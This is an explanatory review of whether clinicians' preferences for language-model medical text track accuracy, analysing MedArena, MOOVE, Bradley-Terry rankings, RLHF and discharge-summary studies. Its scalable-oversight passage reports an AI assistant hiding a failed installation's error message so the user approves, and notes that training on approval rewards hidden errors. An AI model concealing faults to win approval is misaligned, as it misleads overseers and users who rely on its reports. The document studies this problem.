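# When clinicians prefer model-written text that is not more accurate

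## What preference and accuracy measure, and how they can part

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of medical text, including answers to clinicians' questions, summaries of records, letters, and replies to patients. To compare models, researchers often show clinicians two texts on the same case and ask which is better. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and rank the models by how often clinicians choose their texts. Developers can also use choices like these as training data. Both uses raise the question of whether the text clinicians prefer is also the more accurate one.

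Whether clinicians' preferences match accuracy depends on what their votes measure and on the method used to establish accuracy. A ranking of models by votes can differ from a ranking by accuracy even when no individual reader has made a mistake.

### Votes and ratings

In a paired comparison, a reader sees two texts side by side and chooses one. The resulting preference is a judgement that one text is better overall, with no reason given. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built on this method. A clinician types in a question, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the clinician votes for A, B, a tie or neither. By November 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on twelve models. Only 153 votes came with a written explanation. Wu and colleagues used another language model to sort these explanations, and it classed about a third as concerning depth and detail and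 about a fifth as concerning accuracy.

A preference is also relative. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternative, not correct. One MedArena user complained that both answers about a microscope image were wrong. One model had reported signs of a herpes infection where the user saw Pick's disease, a form of dementia, and the other had mistaken brain tissue for liver. If the user had been required to choose between the two, one of these answers would still have been recorded as preferred.

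MedArena hides the models' names, which makes it a blinded reader study, one in which readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. Blinding prevents a reader's opinion of a company, or of machines in general, from influencing the judgment. Readers still see surface features, the properties they can notice without checking any fact (length, layout, fluency, a confident tone).

A rubric rating is narrower than a preference vote because the reader scores one named quality, such as accuracy or harmlessness, on a fixed scale. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. When the same clinician both votes and rates, a researcher can check whether the two agree.

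### Rated accuracy and checked accuracy

Rated accuracy is how accurate a reader believes a text to be, so an error that the reader misses does not lower it. Checked accuracy is how well the text agrees with something outside the reader, such as a patient's record, a reference answer or the judgment of an independent panel. Suppose a discharge letter gives a dose of 50 mg where the chart has 25 mg. This is a hallucination, a statement that the source or established knowledge does not support. A physician without the chart may find the letter faultless and rate it as highly accurate, but the wrong dose still lowers its checked accuracy. Checking is also fallible, since a reference answer can be out of date and panel members can make mistakes, but the panel has at least looked for errors.

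Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured the gap between preference and accuracy in non-medical text (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides). Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs of several models, and the three researchers annotated a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the model had been told to write in an assertive tone.

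A side test in the same study hints at the reason. The researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different request. These answers were less relevant, but their facts were no worse. The workers still marked them down for factual errors, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. Accuracy ratings seem to partly reflect the reader's general impression. These readers were not clinicians, and the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis did the "expert" check themselves, so the size of the gap does not carry over to medicine, though the mechanism might.

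Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts, and that fluency takes less effort to judge than factual accuracy. Clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds, and an average of two and a half minutes, on each pair of answers. Two typical answers came to about 8,000 characters, well over a thousand words and perhaps five minutes of ordinary reading. At least half of the voters therefore cannot have read both answers line by line, let alone looked anything up, unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen.

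### From votes to a ranking

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because some models meet strong opponents and others weak ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each competitor *i* has a score sᵢ, and the probability that it beats competitor *j* is

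P(*i* beats *j*) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

If one model has a score of 1 and another has a score of 0, the first should win e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%, of their matchups. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. The analyst chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. MedArena ranks its models this way, and so does *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the general-purpose leaderboard on which Wu and colleagues modelled their site.

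Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, and Bradley-Terry can describe them all with eleven free numbers only by assuming a single order from best to worst. As Fang and colleagues explain, no set of scores can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Clinicians could reasonably produce one by choosing A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its detail and C over A for its clarity. More importantly here, a Bradley-Terry score estimates how readily a model wins, and the calculation doesn't include the reasons for the wins.

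### Three kinds of dissociation

Dissociation means a gap between preference and accuracy. The word covers three situations that researchers need different evidence to detect.

A reader may notice an error in a text and still prefer it. For example, one summary of a hospital stay might have the wrong admission date, while another has the right date but omits half the follow-up plan. A physician who knows the date is wrong may still pick the first summary because they consider that the less serious fault. This can be sound judgement, or it can be a serious lapse if the error is in a dose instead of a date. In both cases, preference and accuracy differ within a single reader's choice, and the difference becomes visible when that reader rates the chosen text lower for accuracy.

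A reader may also find two answers equally accurate and sensibly choose the clearer or fuller one. No single vote of this kind goes against accuracy, so any dissociation between preference and accuracy appears only in the ranking from the combined votes.

In other cases, the reader misses the error. The preference vote and the accuracy rating then agree but are both wrong, and only an outside check, not more questions to the reader, will help. One measure of this failure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a human evaluator accepts as correct. A physician who reviews 50 faulty notes and passes 15 of them has a false approval rate of 30%.

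Votes that are harmless individually can add up to a misleading ranking. Suppose clinicians compare short answers from model S with longer ones from model L on 100 questions. S is more accurate on 20 questions, L is more accurate on 10, and they are equally accurate on 70. The clinicians notice every difference in accuracy and always choose the more accurate answer. When the answers are equally accurate, they choose the longer one, which is always L's. L therefore wins 80 of the 100 comparisons, even though S is more accurate more often.

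S therefore wins the 20 pairs in which it was more accurate. L wins the 10 in which it was more accurate and all 70 that tied on accuracy, so L wins 80 to 20. This gives L a Bradley-Terry lead of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A ranking based only on the 30 pairs in which accuracy differed would put S ahead by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because S was more accurate twice as often as L.

The winning text was never less accurate than the losing one, but in 70 votes the two were equally accurate. A researcher could correctly report either that no vote went to a less accurate text or that 70 votes went to a text that was no more accurate. More voters would not help, since a split of 8,000 to 2,000 is the same result with a narrower margin of error.

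L wins in this example because there are enough ties and readers always break them in L's favor. With 20 pairs going to S and 10 to L, eleven ties are enough to put L ahead. If readers had broken the ties by coin toss, S would have won by about 55 to 45. Models that make few errors will tie often, so as models improve, their ranking may depend more on things other than accuracy.

Errors that nobody notices don't change the vote. Suppose L's answer contained such an error in 15 of the 70 apparent ties. S would then be more accurate in 35 pairs, but the vote would still be 80 to 20.

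Analysts can partly guard against this by including surface features in the formula. Wu and colleagues refitted their Bradley-Terry model so that a vote could depend on differences in length, headers, lists, bold type and citations as well as on the language models' scores. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the rest, but length had no clear effect in the refitted model. This is evidence that clinicians on MedArena did not simply vote for the longer text. Bold type made an answer more likely to be preferred, while lists made it less likely. The adjusted scores correlated at 0.96 with the unadjusted ones, although the top-ranked language model fell to third.

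Adjusting for style does not settle which answers are more accurate. In the invented contest, if L's answers are always longer by the same proportion, the adjustment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of being L. Even when it can, the adjusted ranking still does not measure accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their votes do not measure clinical correctness and that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

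### From judgements to model behaviour

Votes can shape models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human judgement scores highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each text a score to predict which output people would rate higher. The reward model again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores individual answers instead of competitors, so it can score answers that no person has read. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

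This process checks facts only to the extent that the voters did. In the invented contest, a reward model based only on length would predict 80 of the 100 votes. One based only on accuracy would predict 30, or about 65 with coin tosses for the ties. A reward model can therefore fit the votes well without tracking accuracy, and Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best. He lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, and adds that they are easier to detect and correct than most. RLHF is also now only one part of training. Developers can reward correctness directly where a computer can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics, but this is seldom possible for a letter to a patient.

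Supervisors who cannot see errors are a more general problem, studied in the field of scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues that covers systems which may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A clinical reviewer can miss errors well before that point, simply for lack of the chart, the time or the right specialty. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular but cannot name the disease. Training on such a reviewer's approval discourages only the errors the reviewer catches, and it rewards hidden errors that make a text look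 better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, illustrate this with a software assistant that suppresses the error message from a failed installation. The user sees no error, approves, and so reinforces the suppression.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed ways to support a weaker supervisor, including debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own output. Yin and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy from the options that specialists can rule out, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. On questions with four options, if 90% of the time a model avoids the option that a randomly assigned specialist has ruled out, their formula gives an accuracy of 70%. The method needs a fixed list of options, which a clinical note does not have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate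 Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

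## Studies in which the same clinicians vote and grade

Clinicians on MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), an online platform for assessing models' answers to medical questions, vote between two answers and grade each one. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 blinded votes in which at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared the answers of 13 models. They concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes in an earlier workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*.

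The questions ranged from short direct queries to full patient histories, with a median length of 46 words. About one contribution in nine involved an image, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians graded the answers on several criteria. The two most relevant here are accuracy, which covers factual correctness and agreement with current guidelines, and harmlessness, which covers dangerous recommendations. A grade of −2 means dangerous or materially misleading, −1 means a problem that could mislead, 0 means mixed, +1 means good with minor issues, and +2 means strong. Grades of −2 and −1 both count as failures.

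### Votes against the voter's own grades

Voters graded both answers completely in 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the voter's grade for the chosen answer was lower than the grade for the rejected one, and how often it was equal or lower. The other columns are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer graded higher | Same grade | Chosen answer graded lower |
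|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Clinicians on MOOVE very rarely chose an answer that they had graded less accurate, doing so in only about 108 votes. When they gave the two answers different accuracy grades, they voted for the one with the better grade 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%.

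Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on a larger figure, the share of votes in which the voter rated the chosen answer no more accurate (39.0%) or no more harmless (46.0%) than the other. They treat these votes as giving no evidence that the chosen answer is safer. But in nearly all of them the two answers received equal ratings, as two good answers would. The scale is also coarse, since an answer with one minor error and an answer with three can both get +1.

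Clinicians can reasonably break a tie on some other ground, but with ties in 37% of votes, tie-breaking could put the less accurate model ahead, as it did in the invented 80-to-20 contest. If every tied vote in a matchup went to the wordier model, its rival would need 79% of the remaining votes to draw level. The overall percentages don't show which models won the ties, so we can't tell from them whether anything like this happened on MOOVE.

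In 19.8% of votes, clinicians chose an answer that they had not graded higher on any available criterion.

### What predicts a vote

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features of a pair of answers predict the vote. They fitted one logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the differences in accuracy and harmlessness grades. A second used differences in length, clarity and completeness. A third used signs that an answer refused the request or urged the reader to seek further care, and a fourth used everything. Their yardstick was McFadden's pseudo-R²:

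R² = 1 − ℓ(fitted) / ℓ(null)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression assigned to the votes actually cast. The null model ignores all features and gives each answer a 50% chance. A pseudo-R² of 0 therefore means that the regression predicts votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that it predicts every vote correctly and with certainty.

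The values are easier to compare as probabilities, so the last column below gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that each regression assigned to the clinician's actual choice.

| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, advice to seek further care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
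| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal" and conclude that it explains slightly more of the votes than the safety grades do, 51.6% against 48.3%. They calculated these shares by dividing each group's pseudo-R² by the sum for all three groups, which treats the groups as separate even though they overlap. The pseudo-R² is 0.588 for the surface features and 0.551 for the safety grades. These add up to 1.139, far above the 0.731 that all the features reach together. Adding the surface features to the safety grades raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety grades to the surface features raises it by 0.143. Roughly 0.41, more than half of the total, is common to both groups. A clinician who finds an answer more accurate usually also finds it clearer and more complete, and the regression cannot establish which of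 these influenced the vote.

Calling the three features "surface" is also doubtful, because only length can be measured without clinical judgement. Clinicians graded clarity and completeness, and an answer can be incomplete because it leaves out a contraindication. Elhassan and colleagues themselves list omitted red flags among the errors that can harm patients. Their result supports the narrower claim that length, clarity and completeness predict votes about as well as accuracy and harmlessness do. A separate figure for length would better show whether appearances sway clinicians.

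They repeated the calculation within six specialty groupings that had at least 100 votes each. The surface share was larger in all six, from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology, and they infer that expertise doesn't protect clinicians against fluent text. That inference would need a comparison group of non-experts, which the study lacks. All six shares also exceed the pooled share of 51.7%, so the surface share is probably lower among the 3,100 or so votes outside these groupings.

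Refusals and advice to seek further care predicted almost nothing, but they were rare. By one count in the preprint, about 1.5% of answers contained a refusal. Clinicians voted on too few cautious answers for the study to show whether they tend to vote against caution.

Winning answers were longer than losing ones. Elhassan and colleagues report that 50% of long answers failed on accuracy, against 24% of short ones, with similar figures for harmlessness. These findings come from different comparisons, so together they don't establish that clinicians reward longer, worse answers. In each vote, clinicians chose between two answers to the same case, whereas the failure rates compare long and short answers across all cases. Hard cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Answers to questions of above-average length also failed on accuracy more often, 39% against 24%.

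### Whether preferred models fail more often

The preprint's central claim is about models rather than individual votes. Elhassan and colleagues gave each model a Bradley-Terry score and compared it with the share of the model's grades that were failures. They used 13 models, but their table lists 12.

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
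| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large* | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| QwenVL Max* | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
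| GPT-4o* | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

*Clinicians also graded this model on image-based tasks.

A rank correlation summarises such a table in one number between −1 and +1. Here, one ranking orders the twelve models from most to least preferred, and the other orders them from fewest to most failures. If clinicians' favourites were also the most harmless models, the two rankings would agree and the correlation would be close to +1. Elhassan and colleagues print a correlation of −0.64 on their plot of preference rank against harmlessness failures, which with these rankings would mean that the favourites tend to fail more. The twelve rows above give a correlation of +0.06, which is practically no relationship.

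The missing thirteenth model cannot account for the difference, because no position in the two orders would bring the correlation below about −0.2. The sign is also ambiguous. If the calculation behind the plot used Bradley-Terry scores, which are highest for the favourites, instead of ranks, then −0.64 would mean that preferred models fail *less*. The correlation from the table would then be −0.06, so the mismatch remains.

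A value near zero is still consistent with the milder claim that preference is unrelated to safety. But twelve models are too few to support even that claim with much confidence, because leaving out one or two changes the result.

| Models included | Correlation with harmlessness failures | Correlation with accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Without GPT-OSS 120B | +0.38 | +0.10 |
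| Without the two Llama models | +0.27 | +0.66 |
| Only the seven models without image tasks | −0.21 | −0.70 |

The results for the two Llama models may be unreliable. The 95% interval for the plain Llama model's mean accuracy grade runs from 1.01 to 2.32, past the top of the scale, which suggests that very few clinicians graded it on accuracy, so its failure rate of 0.0% may mean little. But dropping models that don't fit a claim after seeing the results is a poor way to test it, and the last row shows that a different selection would support the opposite conclusion.

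A larger difficulty is that the models received different questions. In reproductive health, 3.6% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 89.9% for ECGs. If one of two equally good models received mostly reproductive-health questions and the other mostly ECGs, their failure rates would be far apart, but they would split the votes evenly when compared on the same case. Bradley-Terry scores come from comparisons on the same case, whereas failure rates depend on which cases each model received. The two measures could therefore rank models differently even if every vote went to the safer answer. In the table, the five models with image tasks have accuracy failure rates of 26% to 42%, and the other seven are below 19%.

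Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the table to compare models directly. They still take the mismatch between the columns as evidence that preference and safety diverge, but different case mixes would weaken that inference as much as they would weaken a direct comparison.

Their own example is also weaker than it looks. They contrast the preference leader, GPT-OSS, with "a more conservative model" whose harmlessness failure rate is 10.8 points lower (7.2% against 18.0%). That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. Given the gap of 0.09 between their preference scores, GPT-OSS would be expected to win 52% of their matchups, and the intervals around the scores overlap. DeepSeek-Chat, in third place, has the lowest harmlessness failure rate of all. Even so, anyone who picked the top model on this leaderboard would have picked the one with the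 highest harmlessness failure rate, and could not have known this from the ranking.

Several other statements in the preprint don't match its tables. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models have negative average grades for harmlessness and accuracy, but every average for harmlessness in the table is positive, and the only negative average for accuracy (−0.09) belongs to QwenVL Max, in ninth place. They also describe a negative association between preference and the safety grades for both short and long questions, but the correlations they print are for short and long *answers*. The correlations with accuracy and harmlessness are +0.62 and +0.25 for short answers, and +0.01 and −0.14 for long answers.

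A more basic problem is that the length analysis reports inconsistent figures. Its pooled harmlessness failure rates run from 22% to 50%, although no model in the main table exceeds 18%, and a pooled rate cannot be higher than the highest rate in the pool. When Elhassan and colleagues divide the data by question length, the rate of advice to seek further care is between 1.1% and 1.4%, but when they divide it by answer length, the rate is between 5.1% and 7.5%. The same set of answers could not produce both ranges. These analyses may use different subsets of the grades, but the length results deserve little weight until Elhassan and colleagues reconcile the figures.

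### The safety-adjusted ranking

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a ranking in which grades override votes. If a clinician prefers answer A but graded B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the analyst records a win for B and refits the Bradley-Terry model. In their data, this moved several models with better safety grades up the ranking.

Based on the contradiction rates above, the rule would reverse between 4% and 6% of votes, which is enough to change the order of models that are nearly tied. If one model wins 522 of 1,000 votes against another, a net 23 reversals would put the other ahead. Such a small share of votes should matter much less when the models are far apart.

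The adjusted ranking is constructed to agree better with the grades, so it cannot be evidence that the original was wrong. The adjustment can also reverse a sound decision to accept a trivial error for a more complete answer. As described, it would even reverse a vote for an answer that was more accurate but slightly less harmless, so the less accurate answer would win. It leaves ties unchanged, although length and layout have the most room to influence votes there.

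The question matters in practice because developers already use MOOVE evaluations when building models. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 patient cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations, which developers used to align and assess a 70-billion-parameter medical model in the Meditron family. The laboratory that produced the MOOVE preprint also develops Meditron models, one of which ranks tenth by preference in the table and has no recorded accuracy failures.

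### One impression behind every grade

All the comparisons between votes and grades on MOOVE share a weakness, because both come from the same person reading the same text. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that an overall impression affects judgements of particular qualities, which is called the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits Thorndike with the original definition and quotes a later one by Nisbett and Wilson, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the idea to human evaluation of model text and attributes the tendency to mistake fluent writing for truthful writing to this effect.

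A clinician who likes an answer because it is well organised may vote for it and then, without checking much, also grade it higher on accuracy. The vote then agrees with the accuracy grade, although accuracy had no part in the decision. A contradiction rate of 2.1% is therefore consistent both with careful clinicians voting on the facts and with hurried clinicians letting their votes influence their grades.

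The halo effect would also weaken the case for the preprint's conclusion. If clarity, completeness and accuracy grades all partly reflect one general impression, each group of grades will predict votes well and overlap heavily with the others, as they do. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers failing on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on all the other criteria. They took this as a sign that bad answers tend to be bad in many ways, which may be true, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

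A clinician's overall impression of an answer cannot fully determine the grades, because clinicians did separate the criteria when the difference was plain. For ECGs, they marked 86.9% of answers as accuracy failures but only 24.4% as harmlessness failures. The two rates would have been closer if clinicians had graded on overall impression alone. A cardiologist can check an answer about an ECG directly against the trace, but can rarely check a written treatment plan as quickly.

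*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's judgments with those of 204 human raters on MOOVE. The model's grades for harmlessness and fairness differed less from answer to answer than the clinicians' grades did. The paper treats this as a defect in the model, which may have missed real dangers that clinicians saw. That is plausible for harmlessness, but it explains the fairness grades less well, because many clinical questions, such as how to read a biomarker after a head injury, leave little room for an unfair answer. Clinicians who gave lower fairness grades to answers they disliked may simply have been grading the whole answer.

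Elhassan and colleagues also reported that clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about qualities such as fairness and confidence. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. If clinicians often grade accuracy differently, one clinician's grade is an unreliable standard for judging any clinician's vote, including their own.

These grades also measure accuracy as the clinicians rated it, so they don't reflect errors the clinicians missed. Clinicians may therefore have chosen the less accurate answer more than 2.1% of the time. The 2.1% is an upper limit only on how often they did so knowingly, and a halo effect could have lowered even that figure.

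Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues offer one comparison of preference with checked accuracy, though the language model cast the votes. On MOOVE's questions, it chose their version of Google's Gemma model over MedGemma, Google's own medical version, in 58.6% of comparisons. MedGemma scored higher on three of four sets of questions with known answers, including 86% against 78% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. But their model scored slightly higher, 58% against 56%, on HealthBench, where the same language model marked free-text answers against criteria that physicians wrote. Exam questions test different things from open cases, so this is at most a sign that rankings by preference and by accuracy can differ.

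### Formatting and stated reasons on MedArena

On MedArena, clinicians vote without grading, so the site offers no direct comparison between preference and rated accuracy. It does provide a better test of formatting than MOOVE, and some clinicians explained their votes. Wu and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula with five features of style:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = sᵢ − sⱼ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅

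Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or bold type, and each β measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The analysts estimate the language models' scores and the β values together, so if a model wins only because it uses a lot of bold type, the β for bold type accounts for those wins and the model's score falls.

Wu and colleagues standardized the differences between answers, so their coefficients can be converted into chances of winning between two otherwise equal answers. One standard deviation more bold type raises the chance from 50% to about 65%, and one standard deviation more list formatting lowers it to about 40%. For length, the estimate is 53% (interval 48% to 58%). Clinicians on MedArena were clearly not choosing mainly by length, but length may have a modest effect that 1,571 votes are too few to detect. In April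 2025, Wu and colleagues reported the same pattern from the first 1,200 or so votes. Most of those votes are presumably also in the later total, so the two results are not independent.

The raw data still show that winning answers were longer, as they were on MOOVE. But a language model that gives better answers may also write longer ones, and a simple comparison of winners with losers cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. Wu and colleagues could separate them, at least roughly, because their formula includes a score for each language model. The regressions in the MOOVE preprint include no such score, so some of the effect they attribute to length, clarity and completeness may be due to other differences between the models that wrote the answers.

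Wu and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust because the adjusted and unadjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.96. But the correlation mainly reflects the order of the models, and the gaps between them changed more. In the detailed table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 257 points before the adjustment and 161 points after it. Formatting accounts for more than a third of that lead, though the fraction is imprecise because each rating has an uncertainty of roughly 50 to 65 points. Wu and colleagues also name Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top three models in the text, but their ranking tables omit it.

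GPT-4o also ranked differently in the two studies, near the top in MedArena and last in MOOVE's table. It was compared with different models in each, and MOOVE included ECGs, on which it had the highest failure rate of the five models tested. A model's preference ranking may not carry over to other questions or other opponents.

Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that the clinicians who gave reasons for their votes cited depth and detail, and clarity of presentation, more often than factual accuracy. In the results, however, accuracy came second, behind depth and detail but ahead of clarity, so the abstract is right only if depth and clarity are counted together.

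How these explanations were sorted also affects the count. A language model had to assign each one to a single category out of five, so a clinician who found an answer both more detailed and more correct would count for only one of those reasons. A separate category for references and up-to-date guidelines held about a tenth of the explanations. One clinician in that group complained that a model had apparently cited a nonexistent reference, which is surely a complaint about accuracy. In the depth category, a clinician praised an answer for instructions that took account of whether the patient had psoriasis, the kind of detail that can determine whether a treatment is right for a patient.

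The explanations also varied by task. For requests about documentation, such as a template for a clinic note, depth accounted for 75% of the explanations, while clarity accounted for 60% for material meant for patients. Two note templates may not differ in their factual claims, in which case a clinician choosing between them has little to say about accuracy.

People explain a choice by naming what set the options apart. Suppose every clinician puts accuracy first, but the two answers differ in accuracy in only one pair out of five. In the other four pairs, clinicians would have to name something else, such as detail or clarity. Accuracy would then appear in a fifth of the explanations, about the share that Wu and colleagues found, even though no clinician had ignored it.

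The explanations don't show that clinicians generally checked the facts, either. One voter identified the tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease in a microscope image and pointed out that the losing model had described a balloon-shaped structure that was not there, so that clinician had clearly compared the answers with the image. Another wrote only that one answer had more detailed information, which doesn't show whether the clinician checked that the added details were true.

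## Blinded comparisons with physicians' text that also count errors

On MOOVE and MedArena, clinicians compared answers from different models, and no one checked the answers for errors separately from the vote. Other researchers have compared model text with text that people wrote for the same case, without telling readers who wrote which, and in most studies they also recorded errors. Readers preferred the model's text in some studies and the physicians' text in others. Sometimes they liked both about equally even though one contained more errors.

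### Errors that a record can settle

What counts as an error depends on what the checker compares the text with. A discharge summary mostly restates a patient's notes, so a checker who has the notes can check whether the patient received an antibiotic and for how long. To judge whether that antibiotic was safe with the patient's other drugs, the checker needs a guideline, a drug label or a specialist. A reader who lacks the relevant knowledge may not suspect there is anything to look up.

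Some errors are easy to miss even with the record at hand. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4 that said a patient's diabetes medication was to be increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. A physician would expect the invented reason, so only a reader who checked the entry would catch the error.

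Errors also differ in whether they add something false or leave something out. A reader can question a false statement on the page, but notices an omission only by knowing the case, consulting the record or expecting the item to appear. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, because a longer text has more room for false statements and a shorter one leaves more out.

### Summaries of patients' records

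*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, includes one of the most careful error counts. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, the notes from 100 hospital stays of three to six days. For each stay, it wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary, which explains why the patient came in and what happened. The hospital's physicians had already written their own versions during routine care. Twenty-two physicians compared the two versions without knowing who had written which. Fourteen were hospitalists, who look after inpatients, and the other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where such summaries are read.

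Two hospitalists independently searched both versions of each case for errors, using the notes as the reference, and an adjudicator merged their lists.

| Average errors per narrative | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model's narratives contained 1.09 more errors on average than the physicians', and omissions accounted for 0.89 of that difference. Hallucinations were no more common in the model's text than in the physicians'. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may not have been errors, because a physician writing a discharge summary can know things that are not in the notes. A checker who relies on the record has to mark such a statement as unsupported even if it is true.

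Despite the extra errors, the model's overall quality score was close to the physicians', at 3.67 out of 5 against 3.77. Readers rated the model's narratives less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13) but more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent. On average, they seem to have accepted some missing detail in return for a shorter text.

That may have been reasonable, because the model's errors and the physicians' had almost the same average potential for harm (1.35 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 7). The hospitalists gave the model's narratives a higher overall harm score, 0.84 against 0.36, but both scores are below 1, the level for mild and passing distress or inconvenience. Six errors in the model's narratives and five in the physicians' reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm.

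The UCSF researchers also conclude that reviewers preferred the two versions equally, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They report a chi-square statistic of 5.2 with a p-value of 0.27, which is possible only if the test had four degrees of freedom, as it would for a table of three types of reviewer by three possible answers (model, physician, no preference). If that was the table, the researchers tested whether hospitalists, primary care physicians and nursing-facility physicians voted differently from one another, not whether the model's text won as often as the physicians'.

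The merged lists are also unlikely to contain every error. Suppose one hospitalist finds four errors in a narrative and the other finds three, including two of the same ones, so the merged list has five. The second hospitalist found half of the errors that the first one found. If she also found half of all the errors, the narrative has six, and both hospitalists missed one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if some errors are harder to find than others.

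A second UCSF comparison, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, covered "one-liners", the very short statements of a patient's history and complaint that emergency physicians use to make quick decisions. Twenty-one emergency physicians judged pairs from 99 visits and rated the model's versions higher than the physicians' for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

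The physicians chose the model's summary in 50 visits and the colleague's in 38, and called 11 a draw. If the physicians had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four. Preference and rated accuracy both favoured the model's summaries, and accuracy, if anything, favoured them more strongly.

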